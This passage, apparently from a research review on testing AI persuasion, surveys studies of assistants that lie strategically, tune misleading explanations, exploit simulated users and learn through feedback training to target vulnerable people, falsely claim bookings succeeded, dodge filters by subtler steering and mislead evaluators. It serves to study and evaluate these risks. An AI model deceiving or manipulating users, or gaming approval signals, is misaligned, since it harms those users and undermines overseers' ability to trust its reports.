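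For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the next 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the students knowing. It could only choose whether to give a true or a false answer. It would lose the team's trust if it lied too often, so it needed to predict how that trust would change.

In 12 teams, the prediction came from a psychological theory that represents trust by a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion:

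trust ~ Beta(1 + w₁s, 1 + w₂f)

Here s and f are the numbers of successes and failures a person has seen, and w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each counts. The expected trust is the first term divided by the sum of the two terms. With both weights at 1, an assistant that has been right seven times and wrong three times has an expected trust of 8/12, or 67%. In the other 13 teams, the prediction came from a small neural network fitted to records of how teams divided their points.

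The attacker with the learned model lowered scores significantly compared with the first ten rounds, but the attacker with the theory did not (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was also significant. A likely reason is that the theory lacked something about trust that the learned model had captured, and so predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares would have.

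The two attackers are hard to compare directly because they also had different reward formulas, and one planned the whole game while the other looked five rounds ahead. No team had an assistant that lied at random, so part of the damage may have come from the false answers themselves rather than their timing. The attack also needs the immediate information about who was right that a trivia game provides, which is often unavailable in ordinary life. Musaffar and colleagues expect the attack to be largely ineffective in real settings for reasons like these.

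Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed the explanations that came with an AI system's advice without changing the advice itself. Such explanations often list the facts of a case with a number showing how much each one influenced the recommendation. The researchers recorded how 272 people used this information in four tasks, such as judging from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A small neural network trained on these records correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of people's decisions. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in each explanation until the network predicted that people would make the decision they wanted, while keeping the explanation consistent with the recommendation.

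Explanations tuned to favour one group over another led new participants to make significantly more unfair decisions in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. Explanations tuned towards the answer most likely to be correct made people more accurate in the same three tasks. Merely confusing people would be unlikely to produce both effects, so the network must have learned something about how people use explanations.

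This result is closer to persuasion than the games were, because the tuned explanations looked like reasons. They were also deceptive, because they no longer described how the AI system had reached its recommendation. Participants rated them about as transparent and useful as genuine explanations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong, but each participant saw only one type of explanation, with nothing to compare it to.

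### Whether a simulation could stand in for a listener

The fitted models in these studies each cover one kind of task and a handful of responses. Practising conversation would require a far broader model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a broader model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. As in the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, training penalised the model for giving a low probability to what people did.

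Centaur's average penalty on people left out of training was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the response the person gave. Centaur also predicted behaviour better than Llama in a familiar game with a new story and in a logical reasoning task, although its training experiments included no logical reasoning. When it played one game by itself, with its own choices fed back to it, it scored about as well as people do.

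Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to help find a regularity in human judgement. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, the records of an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. One of its explanations was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by following the most reliable expert. This combined two known rules of thumb in a way that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had considered.

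The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers replaced the formula's strict rule with a weighted average of the two, and the new version matched Centaur's accuracy. This is a new combination of known rules, found partly by machine, but the researchers chose the promising explanation and made the final correction. Nobody used the result to influence anyone.

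Centaur has gaps that matter for persuasion. Its experiments are mostly about learning and decision-making, with little social psychology, and the data don't include participants' age, personality or background. Critics also doubt that it simulates human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses does not show that a system produces them the way people do. An influencer needs only accurate predictions, but a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons may fail on messages unlike those in its data, and an influencer looking for new tactics would be sending such messages.

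Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four of Centaur's tasks with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the instructions would have predicted J throughout, but Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. When everything except the sequence of past choices was removed, it still predicted choices better than those models on two of the four tasks. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Its predictions got worse when the instructions changed, so it was not ignoring them entirely. But a persuader needs to know how a change of wording will change people's responses, and a simulation that relies on past answers may not predict that.

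O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found Centaur recalled too many digits and reacted faster than any person could. A long list of facts could be more or less persuasive to a simulated listener with superhuman memory than to a person who forgets most of them.

### Language models as simulated participants

Instead of fitting a new model, researchers can ask an ordinary language model to answer as various invented people would. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They used the simulated answers to predict the effect of each message or other treatment. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85 (where 1 is a perfect match in pattern), and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of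 human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, so the model was not simply recalling results.

The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, the German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. It was also much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which test people outside a survey.

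A model whose predictions correlate highly with results across many different experiments may still fail to choose the best wording of one message. The effects in such a collection vary widely, while those of two wordings may differ by a fraction of a point. If the model's errors stayed the same size but the real differences were only a quarter as large as in the collection, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.37. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) states a related objection in its title. A simulation may reproduce the answers people give now without predicting how a message would change them.

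GPT-4 is an old model, but studies of newer ones also find large errors, especially in predicting individuals. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* (2026) describes a test of 27 models on the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to social media posts. On average, the models were right 70.7% of the time, less often than if they had always guessed the most common reaction (about 79.3%). In a simpler test of likes and dislikes, the best models, including GPT-5.2, scored about 65.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Giving the models more detailed profiles of the participants hardly improved their predictions.

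An appendix to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares a real survey with simulated copies of its respondents, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models came within 5 percentage points of the real results on some questions, but not all the same ones. Someone using the copies to plan a campaign would not know in advance which answers to trust. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports that simulated copies do not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate. For now, such simulations are more useful for finding tactics that work on many people than for persuading a particular person.

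Simulated participants also make it harder to tell whether a weakness is new. Unlike the networks of Dezfouli and colleagues, GPT-4 and Centaur were trained on text that describes human biases. A persuader that practises on either model may pick up a documented bias from it, even if the persuader's own training text did not mention that bias. An evaluator would therefore have to check whether the simulation, as well as the persuader, had been trained on descriptions of the bias.

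### Why a strategy can exploit the simulation

A program that searches for the message with the highest predicted effect will tend to find messages whose effect the simulation overestimates. Suppose the true effects of the candidate messages have a standard deviation of τ points, and the simulation's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of ε. If both follow the normal bell curve, the expected true share of a message's predicted advantage is:

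τ² / (τ² + ε²)

If τ is 1 point and ε is 2, only a fifth of the predicted advantage is real. The table shows the average result when a program picks the best of 1,000 messages and τ is 1 point.

| Standard deviation of the simulation's errors | Predicted advantage of the chosen message | Real advantage with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 1 point | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
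| 2 points | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 points | 13.4 points | 0.8 points |

The less accurate a simulation of people is, the larger the effect it predicts for its best tactic, and the smaller that tactic's effect on real people. In a small experiment, luck can make the best tactic look better than it is, and a larger sample reduces that error. Running the simulation a million more times doesn't make it more accurate, because it repeats the same mistake each time.

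A trained adversary can make the problem worse by leading the simulation into situations that its training data didn't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift. They fitted most of their learner models to people playing under ordinary conditions, then used them to predict play in games that an adversary controlled.

Their results suggest that some of the adversary's success was specific to the simulation. In the two-square game, the adversary moved the learner model 26.4 points above the 50% baseline but people only 20 points. Against Q-learning, where the researchers could generate as much data as they liked from the learner itself, the simulated and actual results were almost identical, at 73.8% and 73.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the people who supplied the data may also have differed from those who took the test.

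A manipulation that works on a model can have much less effect on people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that altering images to mislead artificial networks also changed how people classified them, but affected the networks far more. In conversation, excessive agreement is a likely source of this mismatch. Stanford University (2025) reports that simulated participants often give sycophantic answers, so a persuader that practised on them might learn to exploit a language model's tendency to agree, which real listeners may not share. Developers who train language models on simulated users run the same risk.

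Even a flawed simulation can greatly reduce the number of people needed for a search, provided its recommendations are tested on people. If a simulation narrowed a list of 50 tactics to five, finding a 1-point advantage would take about 56,000 people, including a control group, instead of nearly 700,000. This does not help if the simulation discards the tactics that work, and one built from published text is probably most likely to discard tactics that nobody has described. A model fitted to records of real conversations and their outcomes could retain them, as the small networks of Dezfouli and colleagues did for simple games, but only an organisation with a very large number of such records could build it.

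## Testing whether a model learns about the person it is talking to

A system can learn something about people in general by practising on a simulation, and about a particular person from their replies in conversation. To learn from the replies, it has to infer facts about the person, ask questions that reveal what would change their mind, and fit its arguments to the answers. It can be good at one of these without being good at the others.

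Suppose a resident tells the recycling chatbot that she lives in a small flat. The chatbot could infer that she has little room for another bin, ask whether space or effort puts her off, and then offer her a smaller bin. A chatbot that listed every feature of the scheme might also persuade her without learning anything about her, because the list would include the smaller bin.

Deliberate experiments on people and learning about the person in a conversation both require choosing questions for what the answers will reveal, though such learning does not count as a discovery about human judgement. It therefore matters whether the system in each study probed for information or only tailored its messages to facts that someone had given it.

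### Inferring facts about a person

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that pretrained language models could infer personal attributes such as age, location and occupation from a person's writing, where people often reveal them through indirect clues. Neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training prevented this. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful for showing how early the ability appeared.

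A model that guesses from existing text does not probe the person who wrote it. Staab and colleagues also explored chatbots that do probe, trying to extract personal information through harmless-looking questions. But the chatbots look for facts about someone's identity, which may be little help in predicting what would persuade them.

Newer systems can also get such facts from storage. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites research in which outsiders recovered private information from an AI agent's memory by sending it queries, and other work on how agents' learned skills can retain sensitive details from earlier interactions. These findings show that agents keep information about their users, but not that they seek it out or use it to persuade.

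An evaluator can test whether a model infers facts about a person from a conversation by asking it to guess what participants reported in a survey, then comparing its accuracy with that of guesses made without reading the conversation. A model that guesses these facts accurately may still be unable to predict how the person will react. In the test on Serbian adults, more detailed profiles hardly improved such predictions.

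### Choosing what to ask

Most persuasion experiments let a model succeed without asking any questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, in which a persuader has to ask questions to succeed reliably. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to change what someone does.

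The persuader tries to get a listener to choose its preferred policy proposal out of three. Nine facts describe how each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener doesn't know four of them. Learning two of those four would lead the listener to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader cannot lie, so it has to work out which facts to reveal.

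The listener is a scripted program with fixed preferences. It answers accurately when the persuader asks about its information or preferences, but reveals nothing unless asked. It changes its choice only if the facts it has received make another proposal fit its preferences better, so flattery and emotional appeals have no effect.

In one example, the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A, but the listener favours C and dislikes fast development. The persuader reveals that A would slow development and C would speed it up, and the listener switches to A. If the persuader also revealed that B would slow development and increase public trust, which the listener also values, the listener would choose B instead. A persuader that never asks about the listener's preferences cannot know to withhold the information about B.

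Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of success is:

P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6, then falls because revealing more facts makes a harmful one more likely.

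The 124 human persuaders succeeded in 29% of games. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, succeeded in 18% and did not reliably beat chance. When the researchers showed persuaders what the listener knew and wanted, the model's success rate rose to 78%, compared with 22% for people. The model could work out which facts to reveal once it had this information, but it usually failed to ask for it.

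Success rates over the course of the games support the same conclusion. None of the human persuaders had succeeded after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, so it often revealed too much before it knew what the listener wanted.

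Moore and colleagues also tried changing the game to encourage questions, running 20 games of each version. In the ordinary version, o1-preview seldom asked questions and succeeded in 20% of games. It succeeded in 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn, and in 60% when it was shown an example of a successful game. A hint that it might ask about preferences did not help. Models without special training in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, also asked more questions in the changed versions, but they succeeded no more often because they could not use the answers as o1-preview did.

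A model may score low in ordinary conversation only because nothing prompted it to ask questions. An operator could easily write a program that makes the model choose between asking and disclosing on every turn, so an evaluator should also test the model inside such a program.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* repeated the game with o3 and then replaced the scripted listener with people. In one experiment, people played a listener with assigned preferences, and in another they followed their own preferences. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded when it could and could not see the listener's knowledge and preferences.

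| Listener | People, information hidden | People, information shown | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

With the information hidden, o3 asked the scripted listener 4.7 questions per game but revealed 5.3 facts, including many it should have withheld. With human listeners, it averaged only 0.4 questions per game in the role-playing experiment and 0.6 in the more realistic one, yet it still persuaded about half of them. The researchers calculated that o3's messages in the role-playing experiment would have persuaded the scripted listener in only 2% of games, compared with 51% for the people who received them. The model's success with people is therefore not evidence that it had found out what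 they wanted.

The result is not clear evidence that o3 exploited a weakness either. People never chose worse, by their assigned preferences, than the scripted listener would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Some games contained an option that suited both sides, and people were willing to switch to it. They also volunteered information, which reduced the need for questions.

The 94% in the last row is the least reliable figure. It comes from only 18 games, since the researchers excluded about two-thirds of that experiment's games, mostly because listeners' first choices did not match the preferences they had given in a survey. When the researchers relaxed this rule, o3 no longer did significantly better with the information shown than with it hidden.

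The model o3 may have failed with the scripted listener for other reasons. It may have lost track of the facts or relied on the cooperation that human listeners normally offer. It dates from April 2025, and its score is weak evidence about models released since, so an evaluator should rerun the game on the system in question.

MindGames measures whether a persuader can find out a listener's preferences and gaps in knowledge. It can't measure whether the persuader finds weaknesses, because the scripted listener has none. An evaluator could add a weakness by programming the listener to respond to an arbitrary feature of a message with no known link to persuasion. A model that found this feature within a few turns, in more games than chance would explain, would have learned it by probing the listener rather than by recalling it. It might still fail with people, whose reactions are much less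 consistent.

A test with people also needs measurements during the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recommends asking people for their beliefs after every turn, because comparing only their beliefs before and after the conversation can hide a few isolated jumps. An evaluator could then check whether opinions move more after the model has asked a useful question. However, the model must not see those answers, because an ordinary conversation would not give it that information.

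### Using facts about the person

Studies of personalisation usually give the system a profile at the start, so they test only whether it can use that information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) organised 600 short debates among 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They measured whether participants moved towards their opponent's side.

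GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no profile. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an 81.2% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to about 64%. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same profile information.

That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of adding a profile. The effect of personalisation alone is the difference between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one. The original article reported a significant advantage for the profile, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from a 2.9% decrease to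 a 127.6% increase. The study therefore does not establish that personalisation helped GPT-4.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the larger number, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and therefore plans to personalise the messages in every AI condition. Without an unpersonalised AI condition, the experiment can compare models but can't show what personalisation adds.

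The evidence from Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) also depends on the measure. They had early versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personality traits or moral values. Participants tended to rate messages higher when the messages matched their own traits, but this was not true of some traits, such as agreeableness.

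Matching had a less consistent effect on what people would pay. In one study, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for an iPhone advertised to extraverts. In a later, preregistered study (the researchers fixed the analysis in advance), each of 320 participants saw only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. They again rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay or donate. Extraverts would pay more for the phone regardless of which advertisement they saw.

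That last result separates two things a system could learn from a profile: who is easy to persuade, and which message works on whom. A system that knows only who is easy to persuade can choose better targets but has no basis for tailoring its message to each of them. To show that tailoring works, an experiment has to find that the best message differs between people.

Neither study shows a model probing the person it is talking to. In both, the researchers collected the facts in a survey, and Matz and colleagues also chose which trait each message should address. When they gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it added the facts together instead of integrating them, so more information does not necessarily help a persuader.

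### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Several large studies have found little or no benefit from personalisation, including the levers study, where it added less than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier found that messages tailored to people's demographic attributes were no more persuasive than other messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the model had personalised the messages only slightly. They conclude that personalisation with the models of the time did not guarantee a gain, but they do not claim that it could never work.

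The results may differ partly because the studies used different facts about people. Hackenburg and Margetts used attributes that political campaigns have, such as age, race and party, while Matz and colleagues used detailed psychological questionnaires. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulation, in which giving a model the user's previous answer changed little but adding characteristics such as religious belief had a stronger effect. Simulated gains may not carry over to people, however. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would strongly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. Real people who used the personalised chatbots behaved no differently from those who used a chatbot without personalisation.

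People's ratings of a message can also differ from its effect on their attitudes, since they may enjoy a message written for someone like them without changing their minds. Participants in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* and in most of the studies by Matz and colleagues judged how persuasive a message was, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether opinions changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

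The topic matters too, because a profile helps only if people object to a proposal for different reasons and the profile predicts those reasons. Age may predict why someone objects to a pension reform but not why they object to school uniforms. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with a profile no longer had a statistically significant advantage over human opponents on topics where people held strong opinions. The estimated advantage was still a 64.2% increase in the odds, so it may have lost significance because the sample was smaller.

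Sample size could explain much of the apparent conflict. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of the four main conditions. By Lehr's rule, a comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is 6.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. Their result is compatible with both a substantial gain and the near-zero effects in larger studies.

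A system that infers a profile has a further problem, because some of its guesses will be wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals written for the reader's own group, for another group and for nobody in particular. Appeals written for the wrong group did worst in both of its studies, while correct personalisation beat the generic appeal in only one. If a correct profile adds g points, a wrong one costs c points and the system is right with probability p, the expected gain is:

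pg − (1 − p)c

If a correct guess about the person gains the system 2 points and a wrong guess loses it 3, the system must guess correctly more than 60% of the time to benefit. At 80% accuracy it gains 1 point on average, half of what it would gain if it were always right. A study that supplies accurate profiles may therefore overestimate what the same model could achieve by guessing. But a model that asks good questions might learn things that no standard profile contains, and such a study would miss that benefit.

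As with the appeals written for the wrong group, an evaluator can give the model another participant's profile as a control and see whether its results get worse. If they don't, the model is not making effective use of the facts about the participant. If they do, the evaluator still needs to test the model without any profile, because the wrong profile may itself worsen the results and make the right one look more useful than it is.

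### Whether psychological strategies add to a hidden goal

A persuader may not need to know much about its listener. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral agent tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological strategies.

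In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the agent that had only a hidden goal, 41.5% with the agent that was also given strategies, and 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative agents and far lower for the neutral agent, though the paper gives the neutral agent's rate as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results section.

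The added strategies thus brought no overall advantage. They changed people's ratings of the options more than the plain agent did in financial decisions, but less in emotional ones. In financial decisions, participants also mentioned signs of a hidden motive more often when the agent used strategies (28.9%) than when it did not (13.2%). With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The plain agent may also have used many of the same tactics unprompted.

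The third agent relied more on creating urgency in financial decisions, and more on guilt and on making people feel good in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues describe this as tailoring to the context. It shows that the agent adapted to the topic, which a model can do from its training text, not that it probed to find out what would work on a particular person.

### Repeated conversations and memory

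A system has more chances to learn about a person over several conversations. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations each, 3,080 in total. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and kept the same topic and model throughout.

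Participants' convictions changed slowly. After each conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments, and those who began highly convinced rarely changed their ratings much. They reported more change when the researchers asked directly how much the conversation had altered their views. People can apparently feel that a conversation influenced them while still holding their original position.

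This is weak evidence about how far a determined persuader could go. During the first three rounds of each conversation, the website encouraged participants to challenge the model by offering ready-made replies, such as asking whether it was sure. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations, so we can't tell how much convictions would have changed without them. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

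Carrillo and colleagues could partly predict who would report a change of opinion. Their statistical model explained about 34% of the variation, and trust in language models was the strongest predictor. Like the finding that extraverts would pay more for any iPhone, this result identifies people who are easier to persuade, but not which message would persuade them. The researchers found the pattern by analysing the data afterwards, so it is not evidence that the chatbots had noticed it or probed for it.

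*Talk2AI* (2026) describes the dataset, which links more than 30,000 conversational turns to participants' psychological profiles and their answers after each session. Researchers could use these records for a more direct test by checking whether a model's questions in one session changed its arguments in the next. But the experiment varied the model and the topic rather than memory, so it cannot show what a model gains by remembering someone.

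An evaluator could measure that gain by running the same model with its notes on the participant, with its notes on another participant who has similar views, and with no notes. All three versions should talk to people who have already had the same number of conversations, because people may trust a familiar system more whether or not it remembers them. If the version with the correct notes persuades more people than either of the others, memory has helped.

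The evaluator would then have to find out which notes caused the difference. Notes that only record what a person volunteered show that the system can store and use facts. If the model were probing the person, the evaluator would see it try an approach, record the reaction and change its approach in the next conversation. To confirm that the record caused the change, the evaluator can reverse the recorded reaction in a copy of the notes and check whether the model then makes the opposite choice.

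## Testing whether feedback from many conversations teaches a model what works

A chatbot that keeps notes on one resident can learn what influences that resident. Training it on the outcomes of thousands of conversations could teach it what influences people in general, which is much closer to a discovery about human judgement. But training reinforces whatever behaviour produced the outcome, including forms of influence that nobody asked for.

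Suppose the city scores each of the recycling chatbot's conversations 1 if the resident signs up and 0 if not. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the average score from each result, then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If 30% of residents sign up on average, a sign-up counts as +0.7 and a refusal as −0.3. Suppose also that some replies happen to hint, wrongly, that the scheme is compulsory, and that 45% of the residents who read the hint sign up. Such a reply has an expected score of 0.45 × 0.7 − 0.55 × 0.3, or +0.15, so the chatbot will hint more often, and an honest explanation that persuaded 45% of residents would get the same boost.

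Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things a score can represent: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what people approve of in the few minutes they have to judge; and what a reward model predicts people will approve of. Developers usually optimise only the reward model's prediction directly, though approval and correctness may change too. If people tend to approve of confident answers, the reward model learns this tendency from their ratings, and the language model can then exploit it without interacting with people.

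### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings from its own users. Other language models played the users. The main chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is now several generations old, so the study is outdated as a measure of what models can do, but it shows clearly how feedback can teach a model to treat some people differently.

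The researchers had a language model write about 128,000 opening situations. In some, a person discussed a temptation such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. In others, a person wanted to book a trip, asked whether to try something harmful or raised a political topic. The chatbot replied, and a simulated user rated the reply. The researchers converted the best ratings to thumbs up and the worst to thumbs down, then adjusted the chatbot's weights to favour replies like those that got a thumbs up. They repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

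The chatbot had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost every situation. Within a few cycles, it was encouraging harmful wishes in the therapy conversations and agreeing with extreme political views. Users couldn't see when the booking software failed, and in those cases the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with a population in which most users rewarded sound advice and a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Their descriptions implied that these few were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

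A simple calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Let g be the share of exploitable users, b the gain in ratings from a harmful reply to one of them, and c the loss from a harmful reply to anyone else. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, harmful replies pay only when gb is greater than (1 − g)c. At 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But suppose the chatbot can recognise a share h of the exploitable users and mistakes a share f of the others for them. Its average gain from targeting is then:

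ghb − (1 − g)fc

If h is 90% and b equals c, targeting 2% of users produces a net gain as long as f is below about 1.8%. If recognition is perfect, targeting produces a net gain for a group of any size.

The result therefore depends on whether a chatbot can recognise exploitable people from what they write. This was easy with the simulated users, because the exploitable ones had descriptions that consistently differed from the others'. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, but real people's vulnerability may not show reliably in a conversation.

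Agreeing with people, hiding bad news and discouraging an awkward request are all familiar tactics, and the instructions given to the simulated users determined which of them would succeed. The chatbot learned from feedback whom to use them on, although nobody had told it to look for such people. By the grades of novelty, this is a documented weakness found in particular individuals. The training method explored only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, so it could strengthen only behaviour that the chatbot already produced occasionally.

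### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the behaviour only slightly in the therapy conversations. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

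The public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were poor at detecting the harmful training. Scores often stayed the same after it, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they no longer differed from the original model's. A test cannot reveal how the chatbot has learned to treat the targeted users if it includes no one like them.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, a filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to recognise. In the therapy and political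 conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases that got through.

When the researchers let the chatbot reason in writing before replying, its reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users. But it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, so an evaluator looking for an admission of bad intent would usually not have found one. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to one small model.

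Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cited experiments by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people.

### Convincing real evaluators of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied approval from evaluators who were trying to judge whether a model's output was correct. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. For the questions, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice between two answers and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another 10 evaluators, all students, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

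The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model built for that task or one built from Chatbot Arena data, which comes from a website where users compare replies from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. The table shows how the evaluators responded before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
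|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models were more often right and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training alone.

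In the question task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Inventing statistics to sound authoritative is a known tactic, and the original models already invented evidence, though less skilfully.

The programs are a less clear-cut case, because the model found a way to exploit a weakness that the researchers had already identified and built into its reward. In a pilot study, the researchers had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, and they designed the reward to imitate this habit. After training, faulty programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, which the researchers had not asked for, and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators usually look for.

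In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. All three accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users. Failure to reproduce one experiment does not settle the others, but until someone repeats them with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence that ordinary training makes people worse at spotting errors.

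### Approval and clicks from the public

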